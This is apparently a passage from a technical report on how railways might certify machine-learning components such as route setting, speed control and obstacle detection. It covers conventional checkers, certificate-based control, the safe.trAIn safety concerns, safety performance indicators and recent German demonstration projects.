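Engineers can keep an AI outside the safety function if a conventional system with the required SIL checks its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones. The AI is then allocated no share of the tolerable hazard rate, and the existing targets apply only to the conventional system. This design suits route setting and speed control, where interlockings and automatic train protection already perform these checks. It is much harder to apply to obstacle detection, because no simpler trusted system can determine whether the track is clear.

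Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment. Either a risk analysis shows that the AI's errors cannot injure anyone, or a sufficiently simple conventional system checks all its dangerous decisions and can "take over full responsibility for safety". They add that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. This is impossible on a train without staff. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) mentions that people in self-driving cars become less vigilant when they rarely have to intervene, and relying on a train driver to override the AI has the same weakness.

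Training an AI to avoid dangerous decisions cannot replace a separate check. Developers can penalise unsafe proposals during training, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that penalties alone do not guarantee that the AI will follow the rules on future inputs. A separate layer can enforce a rule by rejecting or correcting every proposal that breaks it.

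### Route setting behind an interlocking

Gabler and Hiremath apply the design to automatic route setting. The AI decides which train should go where and requests the routes, and a SIL 4 interlocking rejects the unsafe ones. The AI seems to need no safety target because it can only request routes.

Gabler and Hiremath's concern is an AI that keeps asking. If it sends enough unsafe requests, the interlocking will eventually accept one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the interlocking wrongly accepts one unsafe request in a million. With one unsafe request per 1,000 hours, the hazard rate is

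10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If the AI gets stuck and sends an unsafe request every second, the rate is

3,600 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour,

or one unsafe route about every 12 days.

This calculation treats every request as a new trial, which is too pessimistic for exact repetitions. Interlocking software is deterministic, so it will reject the same request again as long as nothing else has changed. But the response could change when trains move, points change position or hardware develops a brief fault. An AI that tries many different unsafe requests may also reveal an error in the interlocking's site data that normal route setting never would.

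A trained model cannot meet all the software requirements of the usual SIL 2 design for route setting, so Gabler and Hiremath discuss three other remedies.

One option is to set a performance threshold for the AI, such as fewer than one unsafe request per 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours (about four months) of continuous running without an unsafe request would support this with 95 per cent confidence. The railway could run the AI without connecting it and use a copy of the interlocking logic to check its requests. Unlike a missed obstacle, an unsafe request would then rarely go unnoticed. However, the AI would still have to meet a safety requirement, and the railway would have to repeat the test after retraining. If the AI continued to learn in service, the railway would have to monitor it permanently. The threshold also can't stop a burst of requests once it has begun.

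Another remedy is a second interlocking, developed to SIL 2 and built into the traffic management system. It checks every request before the SIL 4 interlocking receives it, and its logic must be independent of the SIL 4 interlocking's. The AI then has no safety function, and a burst of unsafe requests does no harm unless both interlockings fail. But the railway has to develop a second set of logic, have it assessed and update it whenever the track layout changes. If engineers base both interlockings on the same incorrect plan, both may accept the same unsafe route.

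The railway could instead add a SIL 2 function that counts the interlocking's rejections and disables the AI if there is more than one in 24 hours. This also relieves the AI of its safety function and is simpler than a second interlocking. If the AI made one unsafe request per 1,000 hours at random times, the function would disable it about once in five years. At one per 100 hours, it would do so about every 24 days. Human controllers would then have to set the routes, possibly at a busy moment and with little recent practice. Gabler and Hiremath warn that disabling the AI may not be the safest outcome. The function also cannot count an unsafe request that the interlocking wrongly accepts, so it prevents such a request only if earlier rejections have already led it to disable the AI.

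According to Gabler and Hiremath, the industry has avoided both the second interlocking and the automatic shutdown for conventional route setting because of complications. For an AI, the threshold and the shutdown would work well together, because the threshold keeps unsafe requests rare in normal operation and the shutdown ends a burst of them after the second rejection. A second interlocking gives stronger protection but is probably worth its cost only where the AI makes unsafe requests frequently.

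### Speed control and tasks without a checker

The same design works for an AI that drives the train. The AI controls acceleration and braking, while automatic train protection compares the train's speed and position with its limits and applies the brakes if necessary. Gabler and Hiremath report that suppliers treat driving functions as non-safety functions if automatic train protection fully covers them. Protection systems present difficulties, such as validating braking curves for freight trains whose weight varies from trip to trip, whether a human or an AI drives. The demand rate also matters here, since an AI that often drove too fast would rely on the protection system more often than a human driver does.

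*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* distinguishes the safety-critical railway tasks performed by deterministic, certified systems from those performed by people under detailed regulations. The design fits route setting and speed control, where an AI can work in front of a certified system that stays in place. Watching the track is a task for people, so an AI that replaces the driver has no certified system behind it.

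### The shunting-yard experiments

Reading signals by camera is an intermediate case, because a map can show where the signals are but not what they display. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a self-driving locomotive in a small shunting yard. A neural network looked for signals in images taken from videos of the track. A steering system, which the team had earlier proved safe assuming that perception was perfect, decided how far the train could go.

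The team added two conventional protections, a safety shield and a certificate checker. The safety shield used a map of the signals to accept detections only at known signal positions, and it stopped the train if the network found no signal where there should be one. The certificate checker examined each detection using ordinary image processing. Stop and proceed signals in the yard look alike except for the angle of their markings, so the checker looked for two similar shapes at the right angle in the part of the image that the network had selected, and rejected the detection if it did not find them.

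Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination. In some, they exempted stop signals from the checker so that it could not reject a genuine one. They counted a run as safe if no situation arose in which an accident could happen.

| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Safe runs | Average distance | Correct detections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 | None |
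| No | Except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | None |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 |
| Yes | Except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 8,929 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 |

The two results of 100 per cent are for trains that hardly moved. The network often detected stop signals that did not exist, and the train stopped at the first of them. The shield ignored detections away from known signals. With the shield alone, the train could cross the yard, although the network still made more than 20,000 false detections in the 500 runs.

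The checker removed every false detection but also rejected most of the correct ones, so the two protections together did worse than the shield alone. Suppose the network correctly reads a proceed signal, which then changes to stop. If the checker rejects the new detection, the shield does not intervene, because a signal has already been found at the expected position. The train then passes the stop signal. Exempting stop signals from the checker removed most of this shortfall, and the remaining difference between 80.4 and 82.8 per cent could be due to chance.

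Even with the shield alone, dangerous situations occurred in 17.2 per cent of runs. If each run represented a full hour of shunting, the rate would be more than 17,000 times the upper limit of SIL 1. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the result to their imperfect network and to missed signals that the shield could not catch. The simulation also picked a separate image at random for each step, so it did not reproduce a real journey. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial system would perform, but the experiment shows that a proof about the steering is of limited use when the steering depends on what the network detects.

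Later work provided better evidence for the checker but did not solve the problem of missed signals. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) tested the checker on generated images. In a longer article with the same title, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) repeated the test on scenes from the project's own videos. For the smallest of three networks, the checker reduced false detections from 17,440 to one, but correct detections also fell, from 40,563 to 32,902.

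The article reports that the share of signs found fell only from 71 to 66 per cent. But the checker rejected 19 per cent of the correct detections, which should have lowered the share to about 58 per cent. The published figure appears not to count the rejected detections as misses, whereas they were counted in the 2023 paper. Roßbach and Leuschel say that missed signs need other measures, such as a map of where to expect signs.

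### Checking that the track is clear

A map cannot show where the next obstacle will be, and safe.trAIn assumes that, with current technology, only machine learning can detect obstacles in an open environment. *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024), the final report of the project behind the shunting experiments, concludes that nobody can describe correct obstacle detection mathematically. The project therefore formally modelled only the surrounding system, including the braking decision, and left the certification of the neural network to tests.

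Jackson and colleagues explain that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. A simple second detector can't do all three. If it brakes for a few nearby lidar reflections, it will stop for snowflakes, and if it waits for many, it may overlook a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

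Their solution is to make the AI prove that the way is clear. The AI selects lidar points and submits them as a certificate. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. A small conventional program checks that all the points are beyond the stopping distance and that they cover the lane without large gaps. Any obstacle taller and wider than the permitted gaps would block at least one beam. If the AI does not provide a valid certificate, the vehicle stops.

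Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they made the controller wrongly discard the reflections from the cables, the checker found the gap and rejected the certificate. The checker had 32 lines of code to the controller's 2,162, and the researchers proved it correct by hand. However, the checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock and can overlook a long, thin object.

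The gaps are a bigger problem for a train because they grow with distance, and trains need long distances to stop. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart, the gap between them is 11 centimetres at 62 metres, the stopping distance from 40 km/h. At 556 metres, the stopping distance from 120 km/h, the gap is 97 centimetres, and a person lying on the track could fit between two lines. On an open line, a beam that hits nothing also returns no point, so the AI may be unable to prove that the track is clear even when it is.

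The International Union of Railways (UIC) and the French company CLEARSY have adapted the idea to cameras. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes their proof of concept:

1. A neural network receives an image from one camera and marks the path of the track ahead.
2. A conventional safety controller looks for rails along the edges of that path in the image from a second camera.
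3. The controller checks that the rails are parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart and within the limits for curves and slopes.
4. It calculates how far the confirmed track extends, or reports zero if the check fails.

The network learned from only 650 images from a train simulator game and was about 90 per cent accurate. A wrong path should only stop the train, since the controller will reject it. This design is the strongest challenge to safe.trAIn's assumption, because it uses machine learning to find the track but not to decide whether the track is clear. Henon notes that the method works best for problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

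The safety argument depends on the doubtful claim that only clear track can look like two parallel lines the right distance apart. Suppose the camera is three metres above the middle of a straight track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide stands midway between the rails. The person hides a strip of ground at most about 1.15 metres wide, so both rails remain visible and the controller could confirm the path. Someone standing just outside the rails could also be within the width of the train without hiding either rail. The controller would therefore also have to check the space between and beside the rails, where ballast, plants and shadows make a simple rule much harder to write.

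Henon calls the system a proof of concept, not a product, and says its cameras measure distance poorly. The presentation gives no results for how often the controller accepted a blocked track or rejected a clear one. Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, describes how the controller was developed with the B method, which lets engineers prove that a program matches its specification. Lecomte acknowledges that the work does not cover full certification. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the approach can comply with "the highest safety standards". A B-method proof would show that the controller follows its rules, but not that the rules exclude every dangerous obstacle.

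### Maps, lineside sensors and lower speeds

A railway could also compare lidar measurements with a stored map and treat anything unexpected as an obstacle, much as the Russian lidar system for driverless metro trains does in tunnels. Outdoors, the system needs the train's exact position and heading. A one-degree error in heading shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, enough to place it beside the track instead of on it. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) reports that 56 simulated test cases for an automated shunting locomotive revealed significant deficiencies. Deviations from the map at switches and on curves remain unsolved.

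Lineside sensors avoid the positioning problem because they do not move. CLEARSY (2026) has developed a radar system for a light rail shuttle that compares a section of track with a reference image and reports whether the section is free or occupied. Trains receive the report early enough to slow down, even if the section is around a curve. Such a system needs no trained model, but its designers must still choose how large a difference from the reference counts as an obstacle. It also protects only the sections where the railway installs it. If each radar covered 200 metres, a line of 100 kilometres would need 500 of them. It is therefore more realistic at level crossings and stations than along a whole line.

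Lower speed makes every kind of check easier. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that trains must detect obstacles from much farther away than road vehicles because of their long braking distances. According to *SynRailObs* (2025), one lidar method detects obstacles up to 500 metres away. A train that brakes at once at 1 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 114 km/h. From 40 km/h it needs only 62 metres, but a 20-kilometre journey takes 30 minutes at that speed, compared with 10 minutes at 120 km/h. To limit the delay, a railway could let trains run fast only where fences or lineside sensors protect the track, and use automatic train protection to enforce the lower speed elsewhere. This conventional system would not have to recognise obstacles, but on the slow sections the train would still depend on its own detector to stop for them.

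## What do safety cases use besides a failure rate?

A safety case for a trained model can also use evidence about the model's data, training and tests, along with thresholds that the railway monitors in service. In the German safe.trAIn project, engineers organised the evidence about data, training and tests around 22 known weaknesses of AI, but could not show that they had dealt with four of them. Monitoring can reveal some false assumptions before they lead to an accident. But neither kind of evidence shows that a detector meets its THR unless engineers can work out what it means for the number of missed obstacles. The safe.trAIn project relied largely on expert judgement for that step.

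### The 22 concerns in safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project developed its safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens use the term "AI safety concern" for an underlying problem specific to AI that may make a system less safe. The project took a list of these concerns from the research literature and adapted it to trains. The safety case has to show that the developers have sufficiently mitigated every concern on the list.

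A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test, so the developers make it more specific in four steps:

1. They break the concern down into sub-goals for the particular use. Fog and heavy rain matter for a regional train, for example, but hardly for a vehicle inside a factory.
2. They write verifiable requirements for each sub-goal, if possible with a threshold.
3. They assign each requirement to a phase of development and choose a method that will produce the evidence.
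4. Experts judge whether the evidence meets the requirement, and the result goes into the safety case.

In an invented example, the requirement is that fog with a visibility of 500 metres lowers the share of people the model detects by at most one percentage point. The developers would test this after training the model and attach the result to the sub-goal about fog. The complete argument is a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, more specific claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

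The table shows where the project found evidence for 17 of the 22 concerns.

| Phase | Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Inadequate operational design domain | A documented process for defining and maintaining the domain |
| Data preparation | Biased data, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, poor division into training and test sets | Measures of data quality |
| Training and verification | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, robustness tests, evaluations of explanations |
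| Data and model development as a whole | Poorly planned performance requirements, missing documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poorly understood data, poor model design | Reviews and documentation |
| Software integration | Integration problems | Established practices for safety-critical software |
| System validation | Hardware problems, problems with operational data | Tests on the target computer, field tests, shadow running |
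| Whole life cycle | Too little transparency | Development records and a user manual |

Developers can produce much of this evidence automatically each time they retrain the model, but some of it requires human work. For example, one of the project's tools draws three-dimensional histograms of patterns in the data, which experts have to interpret.

The evidence varies in strength. A robustness test can show that the detector fails in fog, whereas a review shows only that someone considered a question. Explanations are particularly doubtful evidence. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a heat map that marks the pixels a network relied on to classify a picture as a train, in this case the wheels and their frame. Such a map can expose a network that relies on the background. But they warn that methods applied after training give only a representation of the model's reasoning. They say the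 only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present is to use a model that people can understand directly, such as a decision tree. Obstacle detectors that interpret camera images do not usually use such models.

The project created an example safety case and had it assessed. The safety case covered only certain functions and AI-specific aspects of the train, so the assessment was not an approval of a complete driverless train.

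### The unresolved concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not demonstrate the mitigation of four concerns:

- **Synthetic data.** Researchers can measure differences between synthetic and real images, and the project drafted a theoretical argument for dealing with them. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of the problem.
- **Corner cases.** Developers would need a method for finding the unusual situations within the operational design domain, and then good test results in those situations. The train would also need a reliable way to recognise situations that were absent from the training data.
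- **Uncertainty.** A detector may be uncertain because the image is poor, because it has seen too few similar examples, or because the scene lies outside its intended domain. The developers would have to reduce all three kinds of uncertainty and monitor them in service. The project did not address this.
- **Data drift.** The train would need a monitor that notices in real time when conditions on the line change or the detector gets worse. Methods exist, but the project did not apply them to its train.

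These gaps affect the miss rate directly. For instance, if developers cannot find the corner cases, they cannot estimate the share of obstacles the detector misses in every image. Good results for the other 17 concerns do not make up for this, because a detector with accurate labels and well-documented training can still miss every bicycle lying across a rail.

The project set aside the last concern, concept drift, by assuming that obstacles will not change significantly. Zeller and Schnitzer remark that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. The assumption is reasonable for the human body but less so for what people bring onto the track. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters became common may have had none in its training data. Engineers might classify scooters under data drift instead, but that concern also remains open.

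Even if the project had dealt with all 22 concerns, it might have missed others that aren't on the list. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and advise developers to add concerns specific to their own system. They consider the list comparable to established methods of hazard identification, which also depend on what engineers already know.

### From concerns to a hazard rate

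Zeller and Schnitzer say that the obstacle detector's requirements have to be linked to the safety requirements for the whole train, but they do not arrive at a THR or a SIL. They explain that it may be impossible to determine how a particular concern affects the safety of the whole system, so a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists has to set the thresholds by judgement.

A requirement for image labels shows why this is difficult, because the same labelling threshold could have no effect on the hazard rate or a very large one. Suppose the developers allow 1 per cent of the obstacles in the test images to be unlabelled. If the detector finds all of these obstacles, the missing labels hide no misses. If it misses all of them, its true miss probability is about one percentage point higher than the measured one. On a line with one obstacle per 2,000 hours, the hidden misses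 alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour to the hazard rate, which is 50 times the proposed limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The project's separate limit of 1 per cent missed obstacles per demand is easier to connect with a THR, because a railway can multiply it by the number of demands per hour. The railway could then use the 22 concerns to check whether the measured miss probability is credible. If the data were unrepresentative, for example, the measurement would not apply to the line.

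### Safety performance indicators

After approval, the railway has to check whether the claims in the safety case remain true. It can do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), each of which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one of those claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, uses SPIs. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its measurement stays within the threshold.

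Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that may precede an accident, such as unexpected activations of a protective function. For their camera-based train protection system, Gabler and Hiremath suggest failures to recognise a marker board as a leading indicator and failures to enforce a movement authority as a lagging one. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends that developers compare predictions from the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones, and adjust the leading indicators accordingly.

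In a lecture, Koopman (2021), a specialist in self-driving car safety, gives examples of indicators such as how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often its detectors miss objects, and how often several sensors fail together. He also includes defects found in design and maintenance, because an indicator need not concern the AI itself. A railway could similarly count dirty camera lenses found at inspections.

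Engineers can derive SPIs from a THR by working backwards. Suppose that the limit is 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour and the safety case assumes one obstacle per 2,000 hours. The train may then miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the obstacles. If its camera misses 4 per cent, its lidar may miss at most one in 200 of the obstacles that the camera has missed, since

0.04 × 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The table shows how many events 100 trains would produce in a year if each ran for 5,000 hours. The last column shows the number if each event were ten times as frequent as the safety case allows.

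| Event | Per year if the safety case is right | Per year if the event is ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| A train encounters an obstacle | 250 | 2,500 |
| The camera misses an obstacle and the lidar finds it | 10 | 100 |
| Both sensors miss an obstacle | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The railway would notice the change in either of the first two rows within about a month, but it would wait an average of two years for the first joint miss and might not notice it. Leading indicators are useful because they track common events, most of which do no harm.

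The threshold has to allow for chance. If the railway expects ten camera misses a year and sets the threshold at 15, the count will exceed 15 by chance in about 5 per cent of years. If the camera's miss rate doubles, the count will exceed 15 in about 84 per cent. A lower threshold would reveal the change more reliably but cause more unnecessary investigations.

Joint misses are the hardest to monitor because neither sensor reports them. Gabler and Hiremath propose comparing a camera's detections with a database of the marker boards along the line, and investigating cases where several cameras disagree. A railway could check an obstacle detector in the same way, using signal posts and other fixed objects. If both sensors missed a known post at 500 metres, the railway would learn that their range had fallen, perhaps because of fog, but not whether they would have recognised a person beside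 the post in clear weather.

An indicator also helps only if someone acts on it in time. The responses Ratiu and colleagues list include lowering speeds, restricting the operating area, grounding the fleet, and correcting the software, the training data or the safety case. How soon the operator must respond depends on fleet size and how much the risk has increased. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that even a leading indicator may not give enough warning.

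They therefore propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One records every loss that occurs without an earlier warning from the lower-level indicators. If a train hit a fallen tree and no indicator had crossed its threshold beforehand, the railway would learn that its indicators were inadequate, but only after the collision. A second could give an earlier warning by detecting cases in which an indicator for a high-level claim crosses its threshold while those for the more detailed claims below it do not.

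Retraining also complicates the monitoring. UL 4600 requires developers to link the data behind each indicator to the product version that produced it, and to consider whether a software update requires new indicators. A railway therefore could not simply combine ten years of results from ten versions of a detector.

### Targets for the railway and indicators for the AI

Gabler and Hiremath propose combining the traditional figures with the newer methods. They want railways to keep setting THRs whatever technology they use, and to develop the conventional equipment around an AI to the appropriate SIL. They would give the AI itself an additional measure, such as an SPI, with a target that engineers can test and relate to the THR or TFFR. Their paper comes from an Australian consultancy and reflects their professional judgement.

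They apply this to the camera-based train protection system. The supplier would show that the hardware fails dangerously no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour and develop the conventional software to SIL 4. The AI would have to meet its indicators both in simulation and on a train where the system is installed but not connected. If the AI continued to learn in service, the railway would have to recertify it periodically, much as human operators take refresher courses.

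This division of responsibilities is sensible, but the SIL of the surrounding equipment is not the SIL of the whole function. If the hardware fails dangerously 10⁻⁹ times per hour and the AI makes dangerous errors 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The AI accounts for 99 per cent of that total, so better hardware would make almost no difference. The indicator for the AI therefore has to be nearly as strict as the target for the function, unless another system protects against the AI's errors.

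Gabler and Hiremath also recommend gaining experience with AI in functions that do not affect safety. A planning system, for example, could propose new timetables after a disruption, and engineers could record how often its proposals were safe and efficient. This would show whether the methods of testing and monitoring work, but it would provide little evidence about obstacle detection, which has different inputs and errors.

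Other researchers have tried to give the AI its own number. Braband and Schäbe's failure budget is clearer than Putzer's λ_AI because it gives the algorithm a definite share of the permitted failures, although it needs a reliable statistical model of the errors. An SPI doesn't need such a model, but it can only test a claim already derived another way.

A SIL prescribes development measures as well as a failure rate, so an integrity level for AI would need its own list of measures, perhaps with stricter requirements for each of the safe.trAIn concerns at higher levels. Bishop's criticism of conventional SILs would then apply even more strongly, since no service record yet links such measures to a particular miss rate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also call for dedicated safety specifications for AI.

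### Uncertainty while the train is running

A detector could also estimate how reliable its output is for each image, and the train could slow down when the estimate was poor. Engineers would combine these estimates with test results. Suppose that tests show a miss probability of one in 20 when the detector reports high uncertainty and one in 10,000 when it reports low uncertainty. If the train always slows to a safe speed in the first case, only the misses with low uncertainty remain dangerous. At one obstacle per 2,000 hours, the hazard rate would be at most

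10⁻⁴ / 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or half the limit of 10⁻⁷.

The method reduces the number of dangerous misses, but engineers would still need to test for them. To support the figure of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, they would need 30,000 independent encounters with low uncertainty and no miss. They would also need to know how often the detector is wrong despite high confidence. Many object detectors give a confidence score only for the objects they report, so an obstacle they miss has no score. The train would need an uncertainty estimate for the whole scene, including the parts that appear empty.

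Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe a more mathematical safeguard, a robustness certificate. For an image x, the certificate is a number c such that the model's output f stays the same after any change δ smaller than c:

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ < c.

Developers can obtain such a certificate by limiting how quickly the model's score can change. If a change of size ‖δ‖ can alter the score by at most K · ‖δ‖, and the score for an image is a distance m from the braking threshold, no change smaller than

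c = m / K

can move the score across the threshold. When c is too small, the system can use a fallback, a slower and more thorough analysis, or human help.

These certificates usually cover very small changes. Suppose that c is 0.5 for a grey image of one million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and δ measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of less than 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent of the brightness range, which is far less than the change caused by dusk or fog.

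A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network overlooks a person and the certificate is large, it will overlook the person in all similar images. Certificates can therefore protect against small disturbances that would make a detector lose an obstacle it had found, but they cannot reveal an obstacle it never recognised.

### Can a structured argument hide weak evidence?

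A safety argument without numbers can look more convincing than its evidence justifies. A reader who sees a complete tree of claims, each with a supporting document, may not notice that the most important claim has the weakest support. The tree also doesn't show how much doubt remains when all the claims are taken together.

The safe.trAIn list illustrates how doubts accumulate. Suppose that reviewers are 95 per cent sure that the developers have dealt with each of the 22 concerns, and that these judgements are independent. The probability that the developers have dealt with all of them is

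0.95²² ≈ 0.32.

The reviewers would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure that each concern had been addressed to be 95 per cent sure that all 22 had been. This calculation is crude, since the judgements may be related and one neglected concern need not make the train unsafe. Still, considerable doubt can remain about the list as a whole even when the reviewers judge every concern favourably.

The size of a safety case can also make it hard to judge. Zeller and Schnitzer discuss a safety case by Borg and colleagues for a system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Although the system was meant for very restricted conditions, the argument became huge, and Zeller and Schnitzer could not tell whether it was complete and detailed enough. An assessor of an obstacle detector for an open railway line would have to judge a larger argument covering more varied conditions.

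A failure rate can hide weak evidence as easily as a structured argument can. Gleirscher and colleagues' hazard rate for six camera channels looks precise, but it depends on the assumption that the channels are independent. A structured argument states that assumption as a separate claim, so an assessor can ask for evidence. Ratiu and colleagues also write down challenges to their own claims, such as the possibility that no set of indicators can detect every important change in an open environment, and then look for evidence that would support those challenges.

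This reply justifies using a structured argument, but not leaving out the failure rate. An assessor can use the argument to judge whether a measured miss rate should apply to a particular line, and the rate to see how much risk remains if it does. Expert judgement is also more trustworthy when later experience can correct it. Conventional signalling has a long service record against which to check the judgements behind the SIL standards, but the thresholds for trained obstacle detectors have not been tested in this way.

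### AutomatedTrain and the state of approvals

The German project AutomatedTrain gave the latest large demonstration of these systems. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that the project was presented in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026. The project's partners included Siemens Mobility, Bosch Engineering and Deutsche Bahn. It aimed to let trains prepare themselves for service, drive from the depot to their first station and park again without a driver.

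According to the project handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the partners fitted two trains with nearly identical hardware but different software. One, a Siemens Mireo, drove itself from a siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre. It compared detected objects with a digital map and could sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. The other, from the Stuttgart suburban network, collected data on its normal lines, where Bosch's detector ran in shadow mode.

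Marc Ludwig, head of Siemens Mobility's rail infrastructure business, claims in Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the project demonstrates the feasibility of fully automated driving in "open rail systems". The handbook specifies easier conditions than that phrase suggests: a protected environment, a maximum speed of 40 km/h, track with European train control equipment and a safety driver on board. At such a low speed, the detector needs only a short range. The demonstration showed that the parts of the system can work together on a real train, but not how often the detector would miss an obstacle on an open line.

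The project also did some of the work that an approval would require. Its partners followed the first five phases of EN 50126, which run from the initial concept to dividing the requirements among subsystems. The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined the architecture and requirements. Later phases cover the design, validation and acceptance of the finished system. The partners also specified a safe high-performance computer for such trains, but it has yet to be developed. Siemens describes the project as groundwork for standardisation and later approval. Neither Siemens nor Digitale Schiene Deutschland claims a SIL for the obstacle detector.

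A train can run without a driver using conventional software, so GoA 4 alone is no evidence that a railway has approved a trained model for safety functions. Gabler and Hiremath found media reports that an AI-driven upgrade of Copenhagen's suburban railway was planned for completion by 2030, but Siemens' own website did not confirm that the system used AI. The two also cite a review of 141 studies of AI in railways, of which 57 per cent dealt with maintenance and inspection and only 5 per cent with autonomous driving. This is consistent with the statement by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues that railways use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical, though that statement is a manufacturer's general account and not a register of approvals.

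Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* describes the next German project, RemODtrAIn, which builds on safe.trAIn and AutomatedTrain. The project keeps a person in control, combining remote driving in depots with AI obstacle detection. The partners plan to test the detector in daily operation on Berlin's suburban railway, and vehicle testing and validation are scheduled for 2028.
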